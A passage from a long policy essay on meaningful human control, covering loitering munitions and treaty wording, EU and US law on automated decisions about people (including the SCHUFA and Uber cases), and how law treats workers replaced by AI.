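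| Enemy supply lorries of a civilian model on a closed military road, 2 hours, with an operator who can stop the attack | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

Suppose that forty minutes into the farmland mission, families leave the village on tractors and stop beside a tank. The munition recognises the tank and dives. Under Israel's wording, the brigade can argue that its attack was lawful given the information it had at launch. Under Norway's, the brigade was at fault from the start, because it sent a weapon it could not recall, and people were likely to move around in the area. Under the ICRC's position, the answer depends on whether two hours was too long, and 100 square kilometres too large an area, for officers to anticipate the weapon's effects. The ICRC has set no numerical limit for either.

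A firm rule can forbid attacks that would have been lawful. In the lorry example, an attentive operator might keep the attack lawful by stopping it if a farmer's lorry strayed onto the road, but the ICRC's rule would forbid the mission anyway. The ICRC could reply that operators do not always pay attention, and that a rule based on the type of target works even when they don't.

### Vague words in other laws

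The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that all general rules have an "open texture", meaning that in some cases it is unclear whether they apply. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so somebody has to decide the doubtful ones later. Defenders of a human control requirement can therefore reply that critics who call it too vague are demanding a precision that no law has.

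This answers a critic who complains about unusual cases. It is a weaker answer to the disagreement over the tanks, because a two-hour search without a radio link is an ordinary use for a loitering munition. A park rule would work badly if half the town thought it allowed cars. The governments do agree on an easier case, since none of them defended releasing a weapon with no human judgement at any stage, but a rule against that would exclude very little.

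Proportionality is a better comparison. It is also vague, yet armies train officers to apply it and international judges have ruled on it. It became more usable because people applied it to one attack after another and had to give reasons.

The concept of human control could develop in the same way, and it already has some content. According to 한겨레21, Pakistan explained in 2025 that human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether feasible precautions have been taken. Control means the power to carry out those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. Officers already know how to ask the questions about judgement, and the questions about control are mostly factual. For example, an engineer can find out whether a munition stops when ordered to.

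But proportionality acquired its meaning partly from courts that no single government controlled. If each state chooses its own forms of control, as Russia wants, and reviews its own weapons in secret, there could be dozens of different definitions. A treaty that used a vague phrase would need a way for outsiders to examine how armies apply the phrase, such as published reviews or an expert committee that receives reports.

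### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to turn meaningful human control into something engineers could design for. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this theory to derive two conditions for machines.

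One condition, which they called tracking, is that the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The brigade has a strong reason not to kill the families on the tractors. If the munition dives whether or not they are there, it fails to track that reason. It could meet the condition if it recognised the tractors and turned away, or if an operator saw them and diverted it.

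The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know that the munition confuses tanks with excavators but have never heard of the village, while the officer who launches it knows the village but is unaware of the fault. If neither was in a position to learn what the other knew, the army cannot trace a strike on an excavator to anyone who properly understood the risk. The army could fix this by training the officer, but not by naming someone to take the blame.

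Both conditions suggest tests. An army could park dummy ambulances beside dummy tanks and count how often the munition attacks, and it could examine officers on the weapon's known faults before letting them use it. Someone would still have to decide which of the many things that might stand beside a tank to include, and how many trials are enough. Even a munition that wrongly attacks in one trial in twenty, on average, has almost a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in sixty trials (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

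Tracking also permits more than many supporters of human control would like. A munition that reliably turned away from tractors, ambulances and surrendering crews could satisfy the tracking condition with no human watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they think control depends much more on whether the machine responds to human reasons than on how close a human is to the trigger. Pope Leo would not, because no human would have recognised the particular people the machine spared or killed.

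### When a number is worth writing

In a 1992 article, the law professor Louis Kaplow argued that a rule costs more to write than a standard, because lawmakers must study the problem in advance. It costs less to use, because a standard leaves the people who want to obey it and the courts that apply it to work out what it means. In the simplest form of his argument, a rule costs less overall when n × s > F, where n is the number of times it is applied, s is the saving each time and F is the extra cost of writing it.

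If armies launch thousands of similar loitering munitions, a rule makes more sense than having thousands of officers decide separately how long one may fly. A standard is better for a new kind of weapon that few armies have used, since a rule might be out of date before anyone applied it. A treaty could also combine the two by setting a maximum flight time for munitions that nobody can recall and requiring commanders to choose a shorter one if many civilians are nearby.

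Lawmakers could set such a maximum by estimating how likely the facts are to change during the flight. Suppose civilians enter the search area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that any have entered within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/10), or about 18 per cent for a two-hour flight. If governments accepted a risk of no more than 5 per cent, the flight could last about 31 minutes. Halving the search area might roughly halve the rate of arrivals and so allow about an hour. These figures are invented, and real rates would vary from one front to another. Choosing 5 per cent would be a moral judgement, but governments would make it openly and it would apply to all of them.

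States have written numbers of this kind into the CCW before. Its 1996 protocol on mines covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, which also lie unwatched until a target sets them off. No more than 10 per cent of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

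## What the law requires of automated decisions about people, and how courts have read it

Governments set numerical limits on scattered mines, but the laws on automated decisions about people mostly rely on a general standard that a person must be really involved before an automated decision denies someone a loan or takes away their livelihood. Critics of a weapons treaty say similar wording on human control is too vague to bind anyone. But drivers and borrowers have been able to sue, so judges have had to decide what counts as real involvement.

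### Article 22 of the GDPR

A French law of 1978 barred officials and private firms from making decisions about people based solely on an automated profile, and the European Union adopted a version of this ban in 1995. The current EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them "similarly significantly". This covers fully automated loan refusals, for example, but not film recommendations.

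The article makes exceptions if letting software decide alone is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. A firm relying on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have an employee intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". National data protection authorities can fine a firm up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and the person can sue for compensation.

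The word "solely" could have let any firm escape the article by having an employee glance at the screen. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the EU's data protection authorities addressed this in joint guidance. Under this guidance, which does not bind judges, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

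In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning the article into a list of conditions under which software may decide alone, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A firm could then use the contract exception even if an employee could have made the same decision. At present, a bank with plenty of loan officers has trouble arguing that automation is necessary. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal shifts the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that national governments' draft compromise appeared to drop the change, so they may share the concern. The current wording applies until the governments and the European Parliament agree on a new one.

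### When a score is already a decision

A lender in Germany turned down a loan applicant after consulting her score from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it described its method in general terms but said the details were a trade secret. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes legal commentary, SCHUFA also argued that it had only supplied a probability and that the lender had made the decision.

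If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. A German administrative court asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision (Noguera, *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*).

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court had found that banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low, so it made little difference that a bank employee formally took the decision. The EU court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. A credit agency whose customers follow its scores this closely can therefore produce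 them only under one of the article's exceptions.

"Draws strongly" is vague too, but lawyers can count how often a bank follows the score. A bank that follows it in 98 cases out of 100 probably draws strongly on it. The Court gave no threshold, so a bank that follows it in 70 cannot be sure whether it does. The count can also mislead, because careful loan officers would usually agree with an accurate score. Better evidence would be cases where the file gave some reason to doubt the score, such as a debt that belonged to somebody with the same name. If the officers followed the score there too, they were probably not exercising judgement.

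### What counts as an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated the customer a poor risk. When the customer asked how the agency had produced the rating, it cited trade secrets. An Austrian court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose as "meaningful information".

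According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the Court ruled in February 2025 that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because few people could follow either. The judges suggested that a firm might instead say how far different data would have changed the result, for example by telling a customer that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

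The blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2025) explains that a firm may restrict the right on trade-secret grounds only if the restriction is necessary and leaves the essence of the person's rights intact. A firm that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in the information.

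This makes the duty much clearer, because a judge can ask whether the customer now knows enough to spot a mistake. But a firm still has some choice over what it reveals. Several changes might each have reversed the result, and the firm could mention the unpaid bill while leaving out the customer's postcode.

A March 2026 ruling concerned the right to request personal data. Mondaq reports that an Austrian signed up for a German optician's newsletter and requested his data thirteen days later, and the optician refused the request as abusive. Under the GDPR, the firm must prove abuse. The Digital Omnibus would let a firm refuse if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the person was using the right for purposes other than protecting their data. *Brillen Rottler*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that this lighter burden contrasts with the Court's decision. The change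 could matter a great deal to platform workers, who often request their data to prepare a claim over pay or dismissal.

### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for fraud and told them the decision was final. They sued in Amsterdam, because Uber runs its European business from there. Drivers also brought related cases against Uber and its rival Ola, asking how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their fraud scores.

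Uber argued that people had made the decisions about the four accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company said that software first used dozens of rules to look for fraud. Two members of a risk team then decided, under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts before confirming the fraud. The district court accepted this in 2021.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and nobody had contacted the three to hear their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the team worked in Krakow, and Uber gave no examples or figures to show that it had spoken to blocked drivers before deciding. The judges held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. But Uber had interviewed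 another driver before closing the account, and the judges thought this made real human intervention plausible.

The drivers had asked for information, so the ruling did not restore their accounts. Uber had to tell the three drivers which factors its software had considered and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. In the related cases, the court also found that several of Uber's and Ola's systems made automated decisions, including those that allocated rides and calculated fraud scores. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, puts the penalties at €584,000.

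The judges did not need to define meaningful involvement exactly, because they could ask Uber for evidence of what the reviewers had done. Job titles and protocols were not enough. This approach answers well the objection that such a standard is too vague to apply. Requiring such evidence also gives firms a reason to keep better records, although a record can show that an employee followed a procedure without showing that the employee thought about the case.

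The Dutch court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone, so the interviewed driver lost that right along with the rest of the claim. Metikoš objects that people may need an explanation just as much when software has only guided an employee's decision, and points out that Austria's data protection authority granted one in such a case in 2020. Under the Dutch court's reading, a platform may avoid both the ban and the duty to explain by adding a brief interview.

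### The 2026 fine and the disputes after it

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. It found that between 2018 and 2022 software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that received the original complaint, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention". Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half the maximum.

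Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says the suspensions were usually brief. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because, by its count, it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed. In October, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* recorded that no court had yet given a final decision.

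The fine does little to clarify what counts as symbolic review, because the authority found no review at all. The appeal may clarify how serious an effect must be. In 2021 the district court reasoned that a temporary block has no lasting effect on a driver, so software alone could impose one. The authority now considers a suspension serious enough because the driver earns nothing through Uber while it lasts, which seems right for someone who depends on each week's earnings.

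Another 2026 case could extend the ban to decisions that platforms make constantly. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation representing drivers claims that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each trip and chooses which driver to offer it to. No employee could review every trip in the time passengers are willing to wait. If the court finds these effects significant, the outcome will probably depend on whether automation is necessary for Uber's contract with the driver. The foundation says no exception applies.

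### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

Article 22 does not cover a decision in which an employee takes a real part, even if the employee relies heavily on software. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of these decisions by treating software for credit scoring, hiring, dismissal and similar purposes as high-risk. The Act exempts military systems, and the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk software.

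Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design such software so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the software. Firms that use the software must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 86, anyone significantly harmed by a resulting decision can demand an explanation of the software's role, even if an employee made the decision. This right fills much of the gap that Metikoš criticised in the draft Act.

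Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to overrule the software, but not that they have time to do so. A platform could train an employee and give them a button to reverse decisions, then set a daily quota that makes it impractical to use. The article is much stricter about software that recognises faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities. An inspector can easily check that two people signed, but Uber's risk team also had two people, and that did not satisfy the Amsterdam judges.

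The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses the driver's problem most directly. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a contact person the worker can discuss it with. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. These duties protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

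Employment status still affects pay and protection against unfair dismissal, and the directive makes it easier to prove. Someone whose work is controlled by a platform must be presumed to be an employee unless the platform shows otherwise. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to declare all Uber drivers employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling*, so drivers in the Netherlands may still have to argue their status individually.

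Reviewing account closures before they take effect could prevent many mistakes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. The survey relies on what workers reported, but even a much lower error rate would be hard to defend when people lose income while waiting to be cleared.

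EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Czech government has a draft that would mostly take effect in January 2027, according to Szabová (2026) in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*.

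The delay matters because a directive, unlike the GDPR, does not by itself bind private firms. A driver in Berlin cannot sue a platform for breaking the directive until Germany passes a law implementing it, although German judges should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a firm may generally let software make significant decisions alone, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The firm must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have an employee intervene. A decision counts as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that means. This gives people a right to review after the decision is made, which helps more when they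 have been refused a loan than when they have lost their livelihood.

California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed test of human involvement. From January 2027 its rules cover software that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in matters such as lending, housing, hiring and dismissal. To escape them, a firm must use a reviewer who meets all of these conditions:

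- The reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output together with any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A firm without such a reviewer must notify people before it uses the software on them and explain on request how the software reached its result. It must also let them opt out, but for many decisions it can instead offer an appeal to an employee who can overturn the result. A reviewer who sees only a fraud score and a "confirm" button would fail the test, because they have no other information to analyse. The rules set no minimum time for the analysis.

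Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the governor signed its replacement on 14 May. The new law drops much of the Act's wider risk-management system in favour of notices, record-keeping and human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. It applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A firm therefore cannot avoid the law simply by having an employee make the final decision.

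The Colorado law should take effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the state's AI legislation in court. In mid-2026 the legal news site LawFuel reported that a stay blocked enforcement of both the old law and the new one until shortly after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

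### The driver's case, step by step

In the earlier example, software closed a ride-hailing driver's account on suspicion of fraud. If the driver works in Milan, a lawyer would start with the GDPR.

1. **Effect.** The closure ends the driver's contract and income from the platform, so it is significant.
2. **Human involvement.** There was none. If the platform claims otherwise, the Amsterdam ruling suggests that it must show what its employee actually did.
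3. **Exceptions.** The platform will probably say that it needs automation to perform its contracts safely. This might justify blocking the account for an hour while someone checks for fraud. It is a poor justification for closing it permanently, since an employee could easily decide that the next day.
4. **Safeguards.** Even if an exception applied, the platform would have broken the law, because its standard message gave the driver no way to respond or reach an employee.
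5. **Explanation.** The driver can demand one, normally within a month. It might reveal that the software took three long detours for fraud, and the driver could then show that a bridge was closed that week.
6. **Remedy.** The driver can complain to the data protection authority or sue for compensation.

Drivers are less certain to get their accounts back. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that in April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed by algorithm. But ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers* describes the ruling as a default judgment, which a court gives when the other side does not defend the case. It is therefore a weak precedent. Complaining to a regulator can also take years. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine for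 automated deactivations came in 2026.

Because Italy has adopted the directive, the driver in Milan can also argue more simply that the platform needed a person to make the decision and no person did. This argument does not require the driver to discuss contracts or consent. The driver can also demand a review and an answer within two weeks.

The result changes if an employee was involved. The table compares three versions of the closure under each law, assuming the law is in force and covers the driver's work.

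| Law | Software closes the account alone | An employee clicks "confirm" without studying the case | An employee studies the case and closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Forbidden without an exception | Treated as automated | Outside Article 22 |
| Platform Work Directive | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed, with written reasons and a review on request |
| Britain | Allowed, with safeguards | Treated as automated | No special safeguards |
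| California | Allowed, with notice and an opt-out or appeal | Treated as automated | Outside the rules |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered | Covered if the software materially influenced the employee |

The directive requires a human being to take the decision but does not define what that involves, so it is unclear whether a careless click is enough. A judge could borrow the Amsterdam court's reasoning and hold that a person who only clicks has not taken a decision. The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people with the competence and authority to override the software, which supports this reading. Until a court adopts it, a platform can argue that a click is a decision.

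### Where a firm can still comply on paper

Courts have made the standard much more precise since 2023. A lender can no longer assume that a score counts only as advice or that a formula counts as an explanation, and a platform can't rely on a reviewer's job title as proof of real human review. Judges did this case by case, giving reasons each time, as they had with proportionality. They could do so because drivers and customers brought the cases and judges could demand evidence from the firms. The families of people killed by an autonomous weapon will seldom be able to bring a case or have a judge obtain the evidence.

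The rulings are clearest about firms that did almost no human review, and less helpful about a firm that prepares for a lawsuit. Such a firm could telephone every driver, read out the accusation, record the answer and close the account anyway. It could also have software draft different reasons for each case, for an employee to sign. The interview in the Amsterdam case persuaded the judges, but they did not have to decide whether the employee had listened.

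None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. An employee who handles 300 closures in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. That may be enough to read a fraud score and glance at a map, but hardly enough to find out whether a bridge was closed. Regulators could make it harder to pass off such review as judgement by requiring firms to report how many cases each employee handles, how often drivers are heard before a decision and how often the employee rejects the software's recommendation. A low rejection rate would not prove that the review was empty, but a platform whose reviewers had approved 50,000 closures in a row would find it difficult to show that they were exercising judgement.

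## Whether law can shape the decision to replace workers with machines

If an insurer replaces forty clerks with software that settles claims, people, its directors, made that decision, so a law requiring human involvement in it would not help the clerks. Legislators who want to protect them have to impose a different requirement.

In paragraphs 151 to 156 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo proposes that every introduction of automation come with verifiable measures for employment, retraining and workers' participation. An inspector could check whether the insurer paid for courses, and how many of the forty clerks had work a year later. Leo's idea of moral judgement also seems to require that the directors give the clerks' interests enough weight, which would be much harder to check.

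### Redundancy talks and works councils

A 1998 EU directive requires an employer planning collective redundancies to consult the workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement". The employer must give its reasons in writing, and the talks must cover ways to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects, for instance through retraining. The employer must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days later. The insurer's directors would therefore have to defend their plan to people with a reason to challenge it, but they could still reject every suggestion and close the department.

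The talks may also start late. In 2009, in a case about a Fujitsu Siemens factory in Finland, the EU Court of Justice held that the duty to consult begins once a strategic decision compels the employer to contemplate redundancies. By then the insurer could have chosen the software, leaving only the number and terms of the dismissals to discuss.

German employees can elect a works council, which employers must consult while they are still planning new technology. Since 2021 the statute has mentioned AI by name, and a council that has to assess an AI system may bring in an expert at the employer's expense. In firms with more than twenty employees, an employer planning a major change, such as closing a large department, must also negotiate two documents with the council. The reconciliation of interests settles whether, when and how the change will happen. The social plan sets out severance pay,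 retraining and other help for employees harmed by the change. If the talks fail, a conciliation board with a neutral chair can impose a social plan but not a reconciliation of interests. The council can therefore make the change more expensive, but the employer still decides whether to go ahead.

Works councils have a veto over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Most office software logs who did what, so a council can withhold consent until the employer guarantees jobs. But in January 2024 Hamburg's labour court declined to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the company could not see what they did there. The veto may therefore be weakest when the most jobs are at stake, because software that replaces clerks entirely leaves nobody to monitor.

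### What unions have won

In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The agreement that ended the strike let studios use AI, but machine-written text did not count as literary or source material. A studio that gave a writer a chatbot's draft to improve had to disclose its source and could not use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. This removed much of the saving from generating the draft. The agreement ran only until May 2026, so the writers had to bargain for these terms again.

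Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their six-year contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets employers add semi-automated equipment only on conditions that protect jobs. In 1960, by contrast, West Coast dockworkers gave employers the freedom to mechanise in return for about $29 million over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed wages.

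These unions had a real say because they could refuse to sign. Dockworkers can close a port by striking, but an insurer that is about to replace its forty clerks with machines has little to fear from a strike. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. The shippers and shoppers who pay for a slower port also have no part in the bargain.

### Four dismissals in China

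Chinese law lets an employer end a contract, with severance pay, if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides have failed to agree on new terms. Since December 2025, courts and officials have published at least four cases in which an employer argued that AI was such a change, and the employer lost each time.

The first worker, named only as Liu, had collected map data by hand in Beijing since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in 2024 and abolished his department. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrators and two courts found that the company had freely chosen the technology in the ordinary course of business, should have foreseen the risk, and had shifted that risk onto Liu by dismissing him.

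In Hangzhou, a man named Zhou checked the output of language models until other language models took over the job. His employer offered him a lower post that would cut his pay from 25,000 yuan a month to 15,000. The court did not consider the offer reasonable, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

A Guangzhou judge was more cautious about the general principle in a graphic designer's case, reported in Southern Metropolis Daily's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌* (2026). She said that AI might count as a major change if it had replaced a kind of work in a way the employer could not resist, foresee or control. But this employer had created a new design post, so it evidently still needed designers.

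In the fourth case, a company in Yantai decided before the talks began that a cashier was unfit for its other vacancies, and said during the talks that it would not pursue a transfer. The company's own union objected to the dismissal. The court awarded the cashier 78,000 yuan on top of the severance already paid, according to 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026).

As PC Gamer's *No, China hasn't made it illegal to fire humans* points out, these rulings make it more expensive for Chinese companies to replace people with AI, but do not stop them. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double the statutory severance. A worker can ask for the job back instead, but these four wanted money. If the software in Yantai saved the company 80,000 yuan a year, the company would recover the award in less than a year.

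To win under these rulings, an employer also has to show that it negotiated seriously before the dismissal, and the judges looked at whether it had offered suitable work or training. Someone therefore has to consider what this particular cashier or designer could do next, which comes closer to Leo's idea of recognising a person than most redundancy law does. German judges also ask whether the employer had another vacancy, but they generally accept a decision to abolish a post unless it is arbitrary, whereas the Chinese judges held it against the employer that it had chosen the technology freely.

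Larger layoffs may be easier to justify. Taylor Wessing notes that Article 41 of China's Labour Contract Law allows redundancies for major technological innovation when an employer cuts at least twenty people or a tenth of its staff. The employer must first try changing contracts and hear the views of the union or the workforce. The article could therefore cover an insurer dismissing forty clerks, but not a company dismissing one cashier.

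### The box that nobody ticked

In March 2025 New York's labour department added a checkbox to the form that employers file before mass layoffs, for reporting whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). AI may not have caused any of the layoffs, but employers may also have been unsure whether they had to answer, or whether AI had to be the main cause before they ticked the box. An employment lawyer quoted by Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, expects the checkbox to achieve little without clear guidance.

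New York's legislators passed a stricter bill in June 2026 that would require annual reports from firms with more than 50 employees (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Firms would have to report layoffs, shorter hours and unfilled posts that resulted from AI. A firm that still had not complied 90 days after a warning could be fined up to $500 a day (林, *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規*, 2026). In August the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

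California first proposed much more than a record. In April 2026 its bill SB 951 would have required employers to give 90 days' notice of layoffs caused by AI and barred them from discharging the affected workers in the meantime, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). By July the notice was down to 60 days, though larger employers would still have had to give displaced workers the first chance at other jobs in the firm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) records a complaint from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, that employers would owe duties that did not apply to equally large layoffs for economic reasons.

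The complaint has some merit. A clerk replaced by software needs a new job no more urgently than one laid off in a recession, and a duty that applies only to AI layoffs gives employers a reason to name another cause. The version that Governor Newsom signed on 30 September dropped both the protection from discharge and the first chance at other jobs. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the 60-day notice that employers already had to give must also list the jobs lost, the tasks to be automated and the type of system if AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) confirms that the thresholds and penalties stay the same. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the text names no date, and most Californian laws take effect on the following 1 January.

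Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed national reporting of AI layoffs to the US Department of Labor, but this too would only record the layoffs. A separate New York proposal is closer to what Leo wants. Employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state would have to warn people before automation displaced them, then give them 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place on a retraining programme. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day.

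The table applies the rules to the insurer. It assumes that the forty clerks work in an office of 200 people that stays open, and that the insurer dismisses all of them within a month.

| Rules | Whom the insurer must consult | Added cost | Who can block the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU minimum | Workers' representatives | Delay | Nobody |
| Germany, with a works council | The works council | A social plan | Nobody, though the council may delay software that monitors staff |
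| A union contract limiting automation | The union | Whatever the contract sets | The union, if the contract forbids the change |
| China, under Article 41 | The union or all staff | Ordinary severance pay | Nobody |
| California | Nobody | None | Nobody |

The Californian law does not even produce a record in this case, because it defines a mass layoff as a layoff of at least 50 people.

### What the layoff figures can show

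Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find work, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. According to Giella, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, 21 per cent of the total, in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that 20,992 of these came in November, more than sixteen times October's figure. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, the industry's highest monthly total on record, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).

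The wider labour market looks calmer. Blumenfeld puts total announced cuts for the eleven months at 692,510, down 41 per cent from 2025. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). American employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, and at that rate the cuts attributed to AI would be less than 1 per cent of all layoffs.

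The count also depends on what employers choose to say. In a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, cited by the Californian Assembly committee, 59 per cent said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Employers may want to sound modern to investors but avoid questions when they fill in a state form, which could help explain why Challenger counted tens of thousands of AI layoffs while New York's forms recorded none. Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

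These figures are too weak to show that AI is destroying jobs faster than the economy creates them, so they don't justify slowing automation in general. The case for consultation and severance pay depends less on them, because a clerk of 55 may struggle to find similar work even when unemployment is low. The weakness of the figures is also a good reason for legislators to collect better data. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the data firm Lightcast that an employer's plan must specify the work that AI changes. California's new notice requires something similar, and an investigator can check a list of tasks more easily than a ticked box.

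### Steering automation or slowing it

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that people choose the direction of technology. An insurer, for example, could buy software that helps clerks with difficult claims instead of software that replaces them. Acemoglu calls automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but barely raises productivity, as with self-checkout tills in supermarkets. He and Johnson want governments to stop taxing labour more heavily than machines, to fund tools that make workers more useful, and to give workers more say in their firms.

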